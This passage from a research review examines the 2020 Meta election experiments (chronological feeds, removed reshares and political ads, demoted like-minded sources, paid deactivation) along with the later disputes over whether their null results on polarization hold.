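There are two reasons to doubt that large effects canceled each other out. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content rose without the reported fall in incivility, so there was less to offset any harm, yet polarization did not detectably rise. Large effects would also have to cancel almost exactly to leave so little net change. Small effects would only need to cancel roughly, and the experiment can't rule that out.

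The chronological feed was also a weaker test of the echo-chamber account than one might expect, because it barely changed the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources. On Facebook, like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 48.1%, and cross-cutting sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from sources in the middle rose. People still saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one.

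This suggests that in 2020 Facebook's ranking was not the main reason people saw so much more from their own side. They had mostly chosen friends, pages and groups who agreed with them, and a chronological feed shows posts from those same sources. Levy's finding that the algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing news outlets need not conflict with this, because it concerned outlets that people had just subscribed to at a researcher's suggestion.

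The experiment is therefore good evidence about replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, a policy that legislators and campaigners have proposed. It is much weaker evidence about engagement-based ranking in general, since a platform could stop optimizing for engagement without showing more content from untrustworthy sources. It also doesn't establish what a chronological feed does on X, where the posts and the ranking are different. A later experiment tested a chronological feed there.

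### Removing reshared posts

Guess also led an experiment that removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for the same three months. Posts go viral through reshares, and the researchers thought that removing them might reduce polarization by exposing people to less inflammatory material. They also expected people to know less about the campaign. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports the results, again for about 23,000 users.

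Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Posts by friends fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from groups rose by 8 points and posts from pages by 2. Time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the average user's to 64% above. There was no significant move to other platforms.

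| On Facebook | Normal feed | Chronological feed | Feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| All other sources | 25.6% | 33.2% | 29.2% |
| Political material | – | More | Much less political news |
| Untrustworthy sources | – | More | Less |
| Time on Facebook | – | Substantially less | About 5% less |
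| News knowledge | – | No detectable change | Lower among participants |
| Polarization | – | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The clearest effect on participants themselves was that those without reshares were worse at recognizing recent news events. This drop is clear among participants but uncertain once the researchers weight the sample to represent Facebook users in general. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner as writing that removing reshares reduced political knowledge, a statement that omits this uncertainty.

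Guess's explanation for the loss of knowledge, given to Princeton SPIA, is that more of the reshared material comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares leave people better informed. A platform that removed them would cut some misinformation and a larger amount of real news.

Affective and issue polarization did not detectably change. Neither did trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence.

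This result helps interpret the chronological one. The two treatments changed the amount of political and untrustworthy material in opposite directions, and neither detectably changed polarization. If such material had a strong effect on polarization within three months, other changes to the feed would have had to offset it in both experiments. That is possible, since removing reshares also gave users more posts from groups and fewer from friends, but it is less likely than an offset in only one experiment.

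The ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts was again about 2.6 to 1, so this experiment was no better a test of echo chambers. Only Nyhan and colleagues' treatment, which demoted like-minded sources, changed the ratio.

### Removing political ads

Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads from the feeds of some participants and filled the slots with other ads. The sample, including the control groups, was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted using the campaigns' own data, such as lists of supporters. Such ads made up 62% of the political ads in the control group's feeds. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but Meta stopped running political ads after the election, so the treatment lasted six weeks.

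The estimates below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean more polarization without the ads. The intervals in the second and third rows are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ads removed | Affective polarization | Issue polarization |
|---|---|---|
| All political ads, Facebook | −0.002 (−0.037 to 0.032) | 0.012 (−0.011 to 0.036) |
| Ads aimed with campaigns' data, Facebook | 0.000 (−0.033 to 0.033) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |
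| All political ads, Instagram | 0.004 (−0.025 to 0.033) | 0.013 (−0.009 to 0.035) |

Affective polarization here is the average gap between how a person rates their own party and the other one on three measures: how favorably they view the party's supporters, how favorably they view its candidates, and how smart they think its people are. Issue polarization is how closely a person's opinions on eight issues, including immigration and policing, match those of their own party.

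None of the estimates is statistically significant. The Facebook data are consistent with an effect that raised or lowered affective polarization by as much as the American trend changes it in about a year and a half, but they rule out a much larger effect.

The number of ads and their content give some reason to expect that removing them would have little effect. The average person in the Facebook control group saw 23 political ads a week, and half saw about nine or fewer. For someone who scrolls past 267 posts a day, 23 ads are just over 1% of the week's posts. Campaigns also showed their ads mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Even among people likely to see the most ads, removing them had no significant effect on polarization.

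In the same weeks, the project also paid some people to stop using the platforms entirely. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to deactivate for one week. The effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero on both platforms.

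If staying off Facebook for five more weeks has little effect on how people feel about the other party, it's less surprising that rearranging their feeds for a similar period also has little effect. But a feed that removed only hostile posts could in principle have a larger effect than leaving Facebook, because people who leave lose the friendly posts too.

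## The 2020 election on Facebook: showing less from like-minded sources

Facebook users with chronological feeds or feeds without reshares still saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one. In an experiment with 23,377 users, part of the same project with Meta, Nyhan and colleagues halved that ratio by showing the treatment group about a third less content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. This tested the echo-chamber account much more directly, but the change also had no detectable effect on polarization.

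### How one-sided ordinary feeds were

Earlier research on what people saw on Facebook covered only the small minority of users who described themselves there as liberal or conservative. Nyhan and colleagues had data on every American adult who used the site at least once a month. From late June to late September 2020, the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones, with the rest coming from sources with no clear leaning.

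Feeds varied a lot around that median. Like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the posts seen by 20.6% of users, and less than a quarter of those seen by 23.1%. Only about a third of users got at least a quarter of their posts from cross-cutting sources. Daily users had much the same mix as everyone else.

Most Americans on Facebook were not in an echo chamber, if that means a feed made up almost entirely of like-minded sources. But the fifth who were amount to tens of millions of people.

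Most of this material was not about politics. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news made up 6.7%. Political posts were somewhat more one-sided than the feed as a whole, and 29% of users got more than three-quarters of their political posts from like-minded sources.

These percentages count posts that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read them. The project counted a Facebook post as viewed once it had been visible for a quarter of a second, according to the supplement to Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues' *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026).

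### How Facebook estimated people's politics

Facebook already had software that gave each American adult user a score from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on their activity. Nyhan and colleagues found that the scores matched participants' survey answers about their ideology, party and approval of Donald Trump. They treated everyone above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal.

A page's score was the average score of the people who followed it or shared its posts, and a group's score was calculated similarly from its members. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. For a user with a score of 0.7, for example, a hunting page whose followers average 0.65 is like-minded, a friend at 0.3 is cross-cutting, and a page at 0.5 is neither.

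The researchers avoided calling the middle sources "moderate". Nyhan gave the example of Taco Bell's page in *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, a Reimagining the Internet podcast episode about the study. He said the page probably falls in the middle because people of all politics follow it, not because it holds centrist views.

The method has two weaknesses. It treats a user at 0.51 as just as conservative as one at 0.99, although the results were similar when the researchers left out everyone between 0.4 and 0.6. It also classifies posts by their source, so an article attacking Trump counts as conservative if a conservative friend shares it.

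### Why the researchers demoted all like-minded posts

For people in the treatment group, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, including family photos and recipes. Nyhan and colleagues included non-political posts because they can still signal which side someone is on, and because political posts were so rare that demoting only those would have left some people's feeds almost unchanged.

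The researchers used the strongest demotion that a pretest had shown to be workable. A stronger one would have left some users with nearly empty feeds, because feeds in 2020 consisted mostly of posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, few of which were cross-cutting. Those users might then have changed their behavior just because Facebook had become unpleasant to use. Platforms now show many more posts from strangers, so a similar experiment today could probably use a stronger demotion.

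The demotion worked steadily for the three months, except on the day before the election and election day, when a technical fault let more like-minded posts through.

### What people saw instead

The table shows an average day in each group. Nyhan and colleagues report the percentages, the totals and the like-minded counts. The other counts are calculated from these.

| Posts seen per day | Control group | Treatment group |
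|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) |
| Cross-cutting sources | 55 (20.7%) | 71 (27.9%) |
| All other sources | 68 (25.6%) | 92 (35.9%) |
| Total | 267 | 255 |
| Uncivil posts | 8.4 (3.15%) | 7.2 (2.81%) |
| Posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation | 2.0 (0.76%) | 1.4 (0.55%) |

People in the treatment group saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only 16 more from the other side. Sources with no clear leaning supplied another 23 or so, and the remaining 12 were not replaced. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of seeing fewer like-minded posts, and only to a small extent that of seeing more from the other side.

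The change in political material was smaller still. Guess, a co-author, said in an interview for Grossmann's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023) that 13% to 14% of the control group's feed was political in some way. That is about 36 posts a day. If like-minded sources supplied 55% of these, as they did for the median Facebook user, and the demotion cut like-minded political posts by the same proportion as other like-minded posts, people in the treatment group saw about seven fewer of them a day. On similar assumptions, they saw about two more political posts a day from the other side.

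The experiment reduced uncivil posts by little more than one a day, whereas the chronological feed reduced them by about four. Because people saw far fewer like-minded posts but almost as much hostility, the experiment is a poor test of the idea that contempt for the other party is what polarizes people.

In November 2023, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues corrected the paper's supplement (*Author Correction*, 2023). They removed a table row that misdescribed a measure of Facebook's penalties for breaking its rules, and they listed no change to the results.

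### Engagement with the posts that remained

People in the treatment group clicked on, liked, commented on and reshared fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw. As an invented example, someone who reacts to 5% of 143 posts reacts to about seven, and someone who reacts to 6% of 92 posts reacts to five or six.

Cross-cutting posts showed the reverse pattern. People saw more of them and engaged with them more in total, but were less likely to engage with any given one.

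Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changing an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out material they agree with. On the podcast, Nyhan suggested that people gravitate toward such posts when there are few of them.

The ranking algorithm could explain this more simply. As Dean Eckles, a researcher who formerly worked for Facebook, pointed out in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), a demoted post can still reach the top of a feed if the algorithm predicts that the user will find it very engaging. The demotion would then have removed mainly the less engaging like-minded posts, raising the average engagement rate even if users' tastes and habits stayed the same. Similarly, the extra cross-cutting posts were probably ones that the algorithm would normally have ranked too low to be seen. The published rates are consistent with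 both explanations.

Unlike the chronological feed, showing people less from like-minded sources did not significantly reduce their time on Facebook. People also did not report turning to like-minded media elsewhere, and the data rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD in their use of it. The null result on attitudes is therefore unlikely to be due to people leaving the altered feed or replacing the lost posts with content from other outlets.

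### Eight attitudes, and how small an effect the study could detect

Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight main outcomes:

- affective polarization
- ideological extremity
- how closely people's positions on issues matched their side's
- how closely their views of political and social groups did
- how closely their vote and their opinions of the candidates did
- whether they held beliefs about election misconduct and results that suited their party
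- whether their views of the electoral system suited their party
- whether their respect for election norms did

None of the eight outcomes changed significantly, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. On the eighth, vote choice and opinions of the candidates, the treatment group was 0.056 SD *more* consistent with its own side, the opposite of what the echo-chamber account predicts. The range given for this estimate, 0.001 to 0.111 SD, barely excludes zero, and the result was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

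The study's precision is harder to summarize because several figures describe it. The last column gives rough equivalents in degrees on the feeling thermometer, using the 1978 standard deviation.

| Figure | Size in SD | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum detectable effect for affective polarization | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval quoted by Eckles | −0.031 to 0.013 | −0.8 to 0.3 |
| Equivalence bounds for seven of the eight outcomes | ±0.10 | ±2.7 |
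| Equivalence bounds for all eight | ±0.12 | ±3.2 |

Equivalence bounds, unlike the minimum detectable effect, show how large an effect must be for the finished data to rule it out. Researchers calculate them by adding a margin for chance on either side of the estimate, so an estimate further from zero has wider bounds than an equally precise one closer to zero.

The gap between 0.019 and 0.12 also exists partly because 0.019 is for affective polarization alone, while 0.12 is a single bound for eight outcomes. That bound has to be wide enough for the least precise outcome, which here was vote choice and opinions of the candidates.

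The survey weights may also contribute, since they make the main results less precise. Nyhan and colleagues describe 0.019 as the minimum detectable effect "in the sample", which suggests that the figure applies to the unweighted analysis.

The minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD may be too low even for an unweighted analysis. Eckles's interval also comes from unweighted results, and by the usual shortcut its width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.031 SD. Eckles doesn't say which attitude the interval describes. If it is affective polarization, the two figures are hard to reconcile.

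How this experiment compares with others depends on which figure is used. The equivalence bounds do not rule out an effect as large as the 0.08 SD that Piccardi and colleagues later found on X, although bounds for affective polarization alone would probably be narrower. Eckles's interval, if it applies, comfortably rules out an effect of that size, but not the 0.028 SD reduction that Levy found after offering people subscriptions to opposing news outlets. The two Facebook experiments therefore do not clearly contradict each other.

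### Whether anyone reacted differently

Nyhan and colleagues, like Levy, checked whether opposite reactions were cancelling out in the average. They looked for different effects by political ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy, and how much political and like-minded material people had seen beforehand. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, about 14 would be expected to look significant by chance. They also found no differences by age or by how long people had been on Facebook.

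This is good evidence against large reactions in any of these groups, but weaker evidence that everyone reacted alike. When researchers split a sample into equal halves and compare the effects, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. To be detected, a difference between liberals and conservatives, for example, would have to be at least twice the smallest detectable overall effect, and the correction raises that minimum further.

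### Why so little changed

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations, including that politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook and that Facebook is a small part of where they get information. A big change to the feed can therefore make little difference to what a person hears about politics overall, as the estimate of seven fewer like-minded political posts a day suggests. Guess made the same point to Grossmann, adding that Americans still spend far more time watching television than on social media.

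They also argue that persuasion is difficult, especially during a bitter presidential campaign. Nyhan told Reimagining the Internet that even campaign advertisements, which professionals design to change minds, have extremely small effects. That fits the null result Allcott and colleagues found when they removed political ads. This difficulty better explains why opinions on issues held steady than why feelings toward the parties did, since Levy's experiment shifted feelings slightly without changing opinions.

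Three months may have been too short for this experiment, as for the chronological feed, because Facebook may already have shaped people's attitudes over many years. Guess noted, though, that three months is long for an experiment of this kind. If past use mattered that much, one might expect newer users to respond more than people who had been on the site for a decade, but they did not detectably do so. Newer users differ from older ones in other ways, however, and they too had years of exposure to politics elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments, experiments with new users, and replications in other countries.

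In *Researchers Examine 'Like-Minded Sources' on Social Media* (2023), a news release from Dartmouth, his university, Nyhan cautioned that the findings do not remove all reason to worry about social media, which could contribute to extremism in other ways. For example, Guess told Grossmann that the experiments did not test how platforms affect politicians and other political leaders.

Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding like-minded posts might not have the opposite effect of removing them. They chose removal for ethical reasons, since earlier research had linked one-sided information to polarized attitudes and they did not want to risk making participants more hostile. But if like-minded posts made someone dislike the other party, seeing fewer of them may not reverse that dislike. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether reducing such posts lowers polarization than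 about whether the posts caused it. Levy did increase like-minded news for some Facebook users and found hardly any change in polarization, but they saw fewer than five extra posts a day, compared with the 51 that Nyhan and colleagues removed.

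## 2023–2025: The dispute over what the null results show

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers from the 2020 project in July 2023, including those on the experiments with chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources. Meta presented the null results as good news about its platforms, but the academics claimed much less. Critics objected that the experiments changed too little and that emergency measures had altered the ordinary feed during the study. They also argued that Meta had too much influence over the project, and that changing a few people's feeds can't show how a platform affects a whole country.

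### How Meta, the academics and the press read the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in the company's announcement that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". He added that the papers challenged the common claim that resharing drives polarization. Axios went further with the headline *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization*.

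The academics issued their own statement, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. In it, project leaders Stroud and Tucker say changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes, and that they don't know why. Jaime Settle, who co-led the experiment on like-minded sources, limited its result to "the context of the 2020 presidential election". Neil Malhotra, who co-led the other two experiments, says in the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the research covers only the algorithms of fall 2020.

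The experiments support the academics' version. They tested how changing a person's feed for three months affects that person's attitudes, not whether Facebook's algorithm helped polarize the country over fifteen years. Clegg's sentence is hard to dispute because of the word "alone". In an interview in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, said that nobody serious had denied Clegg's claim. He also said that *Science* was right to object to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

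Some of the papers' wording encouraged a broad reading, however. The title of Nyhan and colleagues' paper calls like-minded sources "not polarizing", although they conclude in the abstract only that reducing exposure to such sources during the election did not reduce polarization. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) complained that none of the abstracts gave the size of effect the experiments could rule out. He quoted the chronological-feed paper's statement that it had enough participants to detect "small" effects of 0.032 SD or more, and found no explanation of why that size counts as small.

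Dean Eckles had expected smaller effects than that. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, he explains that before seeing the results he predicted changes of 0.02 SD or less in every attitude and expected the experiments to have "severe power problems". A null result was therefore likely even if his predictions were right. The data did contradict his prediction that removing reshares would reduce affective polarization by 0.02 SD, since the unweighted interval ran from a reduction of 0.005 SD to an increase of 0.030 SD.

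### Can effects below 0.03 SD add up to a national trend?

Cunningham, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues that small experimental effects are compatible with a large effect on the country. He says the experiments differ from the real history of social media in depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. In his summary, they reduced one user's political content on Facebook by 15% for a month and a half, did not change the feeds of that user's friends and family, and took place after Facebook had cut back partisan material. The month and a half is the average time between the start of the feed changes and the surveys.

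The 15% figure is a reasonable approximation, although the experiments varied. The chronological feed raised the political share of what people saw by 15.2%, but people spent about 21% less time on Facebook, so they probably saw about 9% fewer political posts. Removing reshares reduced the political share by nearly 20% and time on Facebook by about 5%, which works out to almost a quarter fewer political posts.

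Cunningham roughly adjusts for all these differences and estimates that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. The table multiplies a few possible true values of the experimental effect by 10 and 20, and compares the results with the national rise in affective polarization, which was 1.1 SD over about 40 years.

| True effect in an experiment | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplier needed to reach 1.1 SD |
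|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 0.3 SD (27% of the rise) | 0.6 SD (55%) | 37 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.1 SD (9%) | 0.2 SD (18%) | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None is large enough |

So even the largest effect in Cunningham's range, combined with his larger multiplier, would account for only about half the rise. He also writes that the results are consistent with social media causing all of it, but that would require a multiplier nearly twice as large as the one he thinks likely.

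The multiplier also applies in both directions. The data can't rule out that removing reshares made people slightly more polarized, and multiplying that effect by 20 would imply that reshares have done a lot to limit polarization. Cunningham's calculation is a good argument that a large effect remains possible after the experiments, but it gives no reason to think one exists.

Duration matters most, because nobody knows whether the effects of a feed accumulate. The national trend in polarization is about 0.021 SD a year. An effect of 0.0024 SD every six weeks would produce that whole trend if none of it faded, but detecting it would take about 4 million participants instead of 23,000. An effect of 0.03 SD every six weeks would add up to 0.26 SD a year, twelve times the actual trend. So if effects do accumulate, they must be far too small for these experiments to detect, or something else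 must be offsetting them.

Cunningham himself doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise in American polarization. It had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed, and other countries with just as much social media show no consistent increase. Americans also hear much partisan talk elsewhere. He guesses from survey data that social media supplies about a quarter of people's exposure to political news, and notes that around half of the twenty most popular American radio shows are conservative talk. He also cites Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate that cable news could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the US increase between 2000 and 2008.

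Cunningham's remaining reason is that polarization grew fastest among the people least likely to be online. In his summary, he dates this to the years since 2014, but the study he cites covers 1996 to 2012, and he says he knows of no newer data. The evidence ends before social media reached its present size. This reason is also hard to reconcile with his point about breadth. If social media polarizes people partly by changing what politicians say and what television covers, people who never go online would become more polarized too.

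### Emergency measures in the ordinary feed

The experiments compared altered feeds with Facebook's ordinary feed, but Facebook changed the ordinary feed while the experiments were running. Around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that the paper on chronological feeds did not report these measures.

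That paper had found 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to the increase of more than two-thirds under the chronological feed). To see how much of the difference the emergency measures might explain, Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on how often users viewed links from more than a thousand news outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, than in the rest of the year studied. The researchers concluded that the measures could account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

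By a rough calculation, the emergency measures explain between a quarter and a half of the published gap. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the control group's ranked feed and about 4.4% of the chronological feed. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% from election day until the experiment ended, that share would have averaged about 3.0% without them, still 32% lower than the chronological feed's. If the measures had the same effect throughout the experiment, the difference would be 22%. Under either assumption, Facebook's usual algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed did.

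The assumptions are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the experiment counted posts by users, pages and groups that had repeatedly spread misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election rumors could have inflated their estimate of the drop. They add that the public does not know when most of the 63 measures began or exactly what they did.

The objection mainly affects the chronological feed experiment on Facebook, because the emergency changes to the ranking would have altered the control group's ranked feed much more than the treatment group's chronological one. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the changes presumably affected both. Those comparisons are still fair, but they describe Facebook when it showed less misinformation than usual. The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook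 is mostly unaffected, since Meta reactivated their accounts on November 4.

The emergency measures probably had little effect on the polarization result. If misinformation polarizes people, the measures would have made the control group a little less polarized than usual, which would have hidden part of any benefit of the chronological feed. But by the same rough calculation, they removed only one or two untrustworthy posts from the 267 that a person saw each day. The critique weakens claims about how the algorithm handles misinformation much more than it weakens the null result on polarization.

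*Science* printed the critique with an editorial by its editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, and the study team replied in an online letter. The original paper had already included a caution that a different ranking system might have given different results. Thorp decided that no correction was necessary but wanted people citing the paper to know the context before the 2024 election, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its academic partners said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to the same report.

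Meta told Thorp that it had been open about the measures, Courthouse News reports. Wagner said that Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that although the academics preregistered their analysis, platforms do not announce most changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying it could therefore improve its feed until the study ended. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, and the measures had another obvious purpose. They want laws that make platforms disclose major changes and give outside researchers access to data.

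### Independence by permission

To judge whether the partnership was independent, Wagner watched about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He told Hendrix that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that they had "independence by permission" and should not be a model for others. He was concerned about which questions the academics could ask, and did not accuse anyone of changing the results.

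Some of the academics wanted to test new kinds of feed designed to reduce polarization. Meta refused, and limited them to changes that needed no new engineering. It may have classed such requests as infeasible, one of the few grounds on which it could reject a study. The experiments therefore tested feeds with content removed or demoted, or sorted by time, but none tested a ranking that academics had designed to make people less hostile.

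The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood Meta to have refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that providing such data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He did see Meta's researchers offer suggestions freely on statistical methods.

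Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects of the seventeen planned papers and recommended finishing those experiments first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says one could read this as an attempt to make the absence of large effects "the big splash". He also gave Hendrix a more innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyze than the other studies and leading journals like them.

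These complaints do not explain why the experiments found no effect, because the academics controlled the analysis plans and Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication. The complaints suggest instead that the public took four papers about a handful of possible changes as the findings of the whole project. Wagner also thought the timing made an effect harder to find, because polarization is probably hardest to reduce during an election. He would have liked to start almost two years before the vote.

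### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

About 23,000 people took part in each of the main Facebook experiments, while about 208 million American adults used the site. Nearly all the other users kept their ordinary feeds, and publishers and politicians continued to write posts for the usual algorithm.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individuals are badly suited to explaining polarization, because polarization is a property of a whole society and emerges from people influencing one another. Randomized experiments work well when one person's outcome doesn't depend on how other people are treated.

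Suppose a new feed makes each user 0.02 standard deviations (SD) less polarized by changing the posts they see. Suppose also that, once everyone has it, angry headlines stop attracting readers, publishers write fewer of them, and polarization falls by another 0.05 SD. An experiment on a few thousand people would find only the 0.02 SD effect, because too few readers would have the new feed to give publishers a reason to change. Even if publishers did change, the treatment and control groups would both read the calmer headlines, so the difference between them would still be 0.02 SD.

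Switching a whole platform to chronological feeds could also have a worse effect than switching individual users. Chronological feeds show more posts from accounts that post often, so partisan accounts might post more if everyone had one. The objection applies equally to experiments that reduced polarization, since their effects might shrink or grow if a platform made the change for everyone.

Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, describes a tension between making precise estimates and producing knowledge that applies broadly. The 2020 project estimated the effects of a few changes, on two platforms during one election, more precisely than anyone had before. That precision does not make the estimates apply to other years, or to a platform where everyone's feed has changed.

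### Paying people to leave

The feed experiments may have failed because the changes were too mild. One way to test this is to take people off the platform altogether. Before the 2018 midterm elections, economists including Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow paid some of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a month. Their study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, is the usual source for the claim that Facebook polarizes people. Deactivation reduced an overall index of political polarization by 0.16 ± 0.08 standard deviations.

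Cunningham objects to one question in that index, which asked how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. This question showed the largest effect, but leaving Facebook would change the news people saw whether or not it changed how they felt. Without the question, the effect on the index is about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Affective polarization alone fell by 0.06 SD, which was also not significant. Opinions on issues moved closer together by a significant 0.10 SD, so the 2018 result does not depend entirely on the question Cunningham criticizes.

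In the much larger 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people paid to leave for one. Over the five weeks when only the first group was being paid, the payments cut daily use by about 83%. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD on each platform, after adjustment for people who kept logging in. Neither result was significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

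The estimates from the two platforms agree, though, and together they fit a small effect of leaving somewhat better than no effect. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction in affective polarization of 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.05. Nobody preregistered that calculation, and it uses one of eight outcomes, chosen after the results were known. On Facebook, affective polarization was also the only outcome that failed a check for bias from people dropping out, although the people who remained in the two groups had started out equally polarized.

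Leaving Facebook did not detectably change issue polarization overall, but strong Democrats moved further toward their party's positions, and strong Republicans may have moved slightly away from theirs. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving could have made both groups' opinions more Democratic, which would increase polarization among Democrats and reduce it among Republicans.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in France that offered people €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. It found no overall effect on political or social polarization. But only a little over a third of those assigned to leave reported staying off completely. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect effects below 0.14 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size seen in the United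 States.

| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Affective polarization | Issue polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US 2018 | 2,897 | One month | −0.06 SD, not significant | −0.10 SD, significant |
| Facebook, US 2020 | 19,857 | Five weeks more than the control group | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to −0.000) | No detectable change |
| Instagram, US 2020 | 15,585 | Five weeks more than the control group | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) | No detectable change |
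| Facebook, France 2022 | 2,246 | About three weeks | No detectable change | – |

These results narrow Cunningham's range. If cutting political content by 15% lowered polarization by 0.03 SD, and the effect grew in proportion, leaving Facebook entirely would lower it by about 0.2 SD. The 2020 experiment found that leaving lowered it by 0.03 SD, and its results make a reduction of more than about 0.06 SD unlikely. Depth therefore can't account for much of his multiplier. For social media to explain the whole national rise, breadth, duration and the other differences would have to multiply the effect of leaving by at least 18, and more likely by about 35.

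However, people who leave a platform lose the friendly posts too, so leaving is not just a stronger version of improving the feed. Like a feed change, it also affects only one person at a time. Allcott and colleagues warn that news outlets might change what they cover if many people left at once.

Leaving Facebook can even make people more hostile. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, describe an earlier experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people left Facebook for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Their attitudes toward other ethnic groups worsened, mainly among those whose offline circles were mostly of their own ethnicity. Facebook may have been one of the few places where these people heard from other groups. The Bosnian experiment had only 556 participants, and when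 Ašimović and colleagues repeated it in Cyprus, they found no overall effect. In the 2021 part of the Cyprus sample, though, the effect again depended on how mixed people's offline circles were.

In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut back on social media for two weeks, and to measure how they feel about other groups. *Nature* agreed to publish the study whatever the result, before the main data collection scheduled for 2026. Because the countries differ in income, inequality and level of democracy, the study may show whether the Bosnian result was due to chance or tends to occur where people rarely meet the other side offline.

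## 2022–2025: Hiding or demoting hostile posts with a browser extension

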